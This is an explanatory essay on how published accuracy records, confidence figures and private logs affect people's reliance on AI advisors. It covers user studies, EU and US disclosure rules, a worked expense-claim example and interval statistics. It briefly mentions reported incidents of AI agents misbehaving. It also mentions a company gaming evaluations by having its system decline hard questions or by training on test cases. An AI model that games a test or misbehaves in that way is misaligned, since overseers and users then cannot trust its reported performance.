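Following an AI more often doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested an AI that gave its confidence in each answer, meaning its estimated chance of being right. This helped the 72 participants judge when to trust the AI, but their final decisions were no more accurate. This can happen if users do no better than the AI on the questions where its confidence is low.

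*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance and accuracy separately. The 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and some participants knew how many.

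| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Without the figure, people relied on all three AIs about equally, because they expected each to get about three of the five right. The figure made them rely less on the two weaker AIs, and their final answers with the middle AI were also better.

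With the worst AI, final accuracy was practically the same whether or not people knew the AI's accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues still credit disclosure with preventing harm, because people who didn't know ended 5 points below their own first guesses, while people who did know stayed level. But the informed group's accuracy also had less room to fall, because its first guesses were right only about 25% of the time, compared with 31% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance.

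With the best AI, participants who knew its accuracy scored only 46%, although copying it every time would have scored 60%. They also overestimated their own accuracy. On average, they were about 60% confident in their own guesses, but only about 37% of these were right.

### Newer experiments

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of information in one experiment. The 272 participants predicted whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was correct for 80% of those people.

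| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its prediction and its confidence in each answer | 82.5% |
| Its prediction, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Stating the overall accuracy raised the odds that people went along with the AI by 31%, but it barely changed their scores. This is unsurprising, since people were right 78% of the time alone and could gain at most 2 points by always copying the AI. To do better, they had to know which predictions to doubt. Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than people without an AI. (With about 50 people in each group, the 3-point difference between the confidence group and the overall-accuracy group could be due to chance.)

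Confidence figures can also mislead. In one study, researchers chose cases so that the AI was overconfident in half of its mistakes. Participants who saw its confidence, or its accuracy on similar people, were more likely to accept those mistaken predictions than participants who saw only the predictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that only some ways of showing a language model's uncertainty help users.

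A high stated accuracy doesn't guarantee that people will use an AI well on hard questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

Accuracy figures may be more useful for choosing between AIs. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer themselves or pick one of ten AIs to answer for them. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each AI, but a third of the bad AIs had high scores too, as if they had done well on a test that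 didn't resemble real use.

The value of a high score therefore depended on how many bad AIs were in the pool:

| Bad AIs out of ten | AIs with a high score | Good AIs among those | Average real accuracy of high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% |

Seeing the scores helped people avoid the bad AIs, though it did not measurably change how often they used an AI. With the scores, people got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when three of the AIs were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain could have been due to chance. People should mostly have answered for themselves in that case, since earlier studies put human accuracy on these tasks at 50% to 60%.

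Another group of participants also saw how good each AI's training data was, which let them identify the one good AI with certainty. They used an AI for only 57.7% of decisions, and missed about five right answers out of 30 as a result. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may all have contributed.

### What companies publish now

AI companies usually announce a new model with benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of test questions. They often also publish a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. These publications normally identify the version and date, and allow rough comparisons between models. But a benchmark of difficult science questions doesn't show how well a model will check an expense claim, and the developer usually decides which benchmarks to announce. Erlei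 and colleagues cite evidence that model cards, which are shorter documents with a similar purpose, vary widely in how informative and usable they are.

Readers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents unless they also know the number of tasks. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That would be about one in 500 if the agents had performed 10,000 tasks, but about one in 500,000 if they had performed 10 million. From the list alone, readers also can't tell whether a longer list next year would mean that the agents had become worse, that more people were using them or that the company had looked harder for problems. The list still shows what kinds of failure can happen.

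### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest towards requiring a track record, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers to state that level and how it is measured in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

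These instructions go to the organization that uses the system, which may not pass them on to the people its decisions affect. The two articles also don't explicitly require the number of test cases, a margin of error or a comparison with human accuracy. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Buyers may therefore have to wait for the figures that the articles do require.

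In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance advised developers to describe the data behind the software and the results of validation studies. Such guidance isn't binding, and the agency relaxed its approach in January 2026.

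A separate federal rule from 2024 came closer to a standard record. It required certified health record systems to give users up to 31 facts about the predictive tools supplied with them, including how accurate each tool is on outside data and how often the developer updates it. Developers could mark some of these facts as unavailable. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping the requirement.

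### The contents of a useful record

Suppose a company is considering an AI that decides whether employees' expense claims follow company policy. A useful record might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version and test date | Version 2.1, October 5 to 9, 2026 |
| Task | Accept or reject expense claims |
| Number of cases | 50 (40 domestic, 10 foreign) |
| Who chose them | An outside auditor, at random from September's claims |
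| Accuracy | 46 right (92%), with a 95% interval of 81% to 97% |
| Severity of errors | 3 valid claims rejected, 1 invalid claim for $2,000 accepted |
| Comparison | Two employees, who judged the same claims separately, were right 85 times out of 100 |
| Changes since the test | New instructions for foreign claims on November 2 |

Readers need the version and date to know which system the record covers. The last row is necessary because a company can change an AI's behavior without changing the underlying model, by rewriting its instructions or connecting it to new data. In this example, the results for foreign claims may already be out of date.

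The record has to identify who chose the cases because a vendor could pick ones that its AI handles well. Customers' reports can make the AI look worse than it is, since people are more likely to send in failures than successes. A random sample avoids both problems. The auditor should also decide in advance how many cases to test, since a vendor who can stop at any time will stop after a good run.

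An error count gives a wrongly rejected lunch receipt the same weight as an approved fraudulent claim for $2,000. The AI makes 8 errors per 100 claims and the employees make 15, so the AI's errors still cost more in total if its average error costs more than about 1.9 times as much as theirs (15/8).

The comparison row shows how good the alternative to the AI is, and it is fair only if the employees judge the same claims as the AI. The game-show experiment suggests that users also need measurements of their own accuracy. Irlenbusch describes an experiment in which managers failed to delegate hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overestimated their own ability. They delegated more after they received feedback on their own errors. A buyer choosing between two products also needs the rival AI's results in this row.

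### How the interval affects the choice

The record gives a 95% interval because 50 cases leave a lot of room for luck. The interval is roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. If many testers calculated one from separate samples, about 95% of their intervals would include the true accuracy. A good formula for small samples is the Wilson interval:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

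Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 46 right answers out of 50, the formula gives 81% to 97%. With 50 out of 50, it gives 93% to 100%, so an advisor with a perfect record over 50 cases could still have an error rate of one in 14.

Suppose an employee knows from long experience that they are right 85% of the time, and the AI's record shows 92%. The AI's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%, so it may be worse than the employee's. If the AI had been right on 460 claims out of 500, the interval would be 89% to 94%, and the employee could be fairly sure that the AI was better.

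The employee doesn't have to wait for that much evidence. Someone who started with an estimate of 0.70 and a prior strength of 10 would now put the AI's accuracy at 53/60, or 88%, with about an 80% chance that it is higher than 85%. If using the AI costs nothing extra, following it is the better bet. But the expected gain is about 3 percentage points, rather than the 7 calculated from the raw figures. If the company would need a gain of 5 points to justify the subscription, it would be worth buying based on the raw record but not on the adjusted estimate.

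### How a split by task can reverse it

Now suppose the AI's 46 correct answers out of 50 include all 40 domestic claims but only 6 of the 10 foreign ones, while the employee is right on 85% of each. If half of an office's claims are foreign, the AI's expected accuracy is the average of 100% and 60%, or 80%, which is lower than the employee's. The employee is the better choice whenever foreign claims make up more than 37.5% of the work.

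The office could do better than either by giving the AI the domestic claims and the employee the foreign ones. If the figures are accurate, it would get 97% of claims right with the test's mix and 92.5% with an even mix.

With only ten foreign claims, the interval for the AI's accuracy on them is wide, from 31% to 83%. But the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the AI's four errors had been equally likely to fall on any of the 50 claims, all four would have been foreign only about once in 1,100 tests. That calculation assumes that the auditor chose the categories before seeing the results, because someone who tries dozens of ways to divide the claims will probably find one in which the AI looks terrible or perfect.

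### Gaming, cost and privacy

Companies will try to look good on whatever the record measures. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards in healthcare changed patients' choices but also gave providers a reason to avoid risky patients. An AI company could similarly make its system decline hard questions, so the record should also count refusals. The company could also train the system on the test cases, which is a reason for an independent tester to keep them secret and replace them regularly. Users then can't inspect the cases and have to trust the tester.

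Good tests can be expensive. By the approximation used earlier, distinguishing 92% accuracy from 85% takes about 320 cases per advisor. If a specialist's judgment on each case costs $20, one test costs about $6,400. Testing five kinds of task for each of five versions a year would cost $160,000, a serious expense for a small AI company, though trivial for a large one. Businesses that do similar work could share the cost. They could also reuse some of the judgments for the next version, as long as the developer hasn't seen them.

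Realistic test cases may contain private information, such as employees' travel or patients' diagnoses. The tester can publish counts without publishing the cases, but even counts can expose someone's private information when a category contains only one or two people. Made-up cases avoid this problem, though they may leave out the oddities that cause real errors.

### Readers who ignore the table

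Many users won't study eight rows of figures, and some evidence suggests that extra information makes little difference even to experts. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 US physicians in 2023 and early 2024 about an imaginary tool called MedAssist. Physicians who received more information about the tool were no more confident in their decisions and rated it no more effective. They were giving opinions about hypothetical patients, so the survey doesn't show how physicians would use such information at work. Good information can also give people reasons for doubt, so the lack of extra confidence doesn't necessarily mean the information failed.

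*Doctors vs. Algorithms* is more worrying because it measured physicians' decisions. An AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses. Physicians who considered the AI less reliable were influenced too.

Prompting people to think about trust may not help much. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared ten physicians who did a trust-calibration step with ten who did not. Those who did the step got 41.5% of diagnoses right and the others 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians who did the step correctly judged whether to trust the AI in only 61.5% of cases.

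Users would probably benefit from seeing only the relevant part of the record, when they need it. Someone reviewing a foreign expense claim could see "right on 6 of 10 foreign claims" beside the AI's answer. This display combines the similar-case accuracy that Behzad and colleagues tested with the frequencies that Lai and Tan found useful. Purchasing managers and researchers could still see the full table. A manager who reads it could also send all foreign claims to employees, so nobody else has to interpret the figures.

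### Keeping a private log

Users can also build their own record by noting, for each case, the date, the AI's version, the kind of task, their own answer, the AI's answer and, later, the outcome. They have to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, or they can't tell from the log how accurate they are alone. Answering every case themselves would defeat the purpose of using an AI, but answering a random one in ten may be enough.

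A private log covers the user's actual work and includes the comparison that published records often lack. It also gives the user repeated feedback, which Irlenbusch concludes can calibrate reliance better than a one-time disclosure. But it can't help when outcomes never arrive, and even frequent users will collect cases slowly.

To compare their own accuracy with an AI's on yes-or-no questions, users need to check only the cases where they and the AI disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect which is ahead. Suppose an employee logs 60 claims and disagrees with the AI on 12, of which the AI gets 9 right. The AI is ahead by 6 claims out of 60, or 10 percentage points. But if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time.

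Colleagues can pool their logs to get an answer sooner, though they may hesitate to record their own mistakes where an employer can see them. Keeping a log can also lead to performance chasing if the user reconsiders the AI after every error. Deciding in advance to review the log every 50 cases, for example, makes this less likely.

A user can combine a private log with the published record. Suppose the AI got 46 of 50 claims right in the published test, but only 14 of the employee's first 20 logged claims. If the published claims were very similar to the employee's, the employee can count all 50 and estimate the AI's accuracy at 60/70, or 86%, just above their own 85%. If the published claims came from a company with different rules, the employee might count them as only ten cases. The estimate would then be 23.2/30, or 77%, and the employee should stop following the AI.
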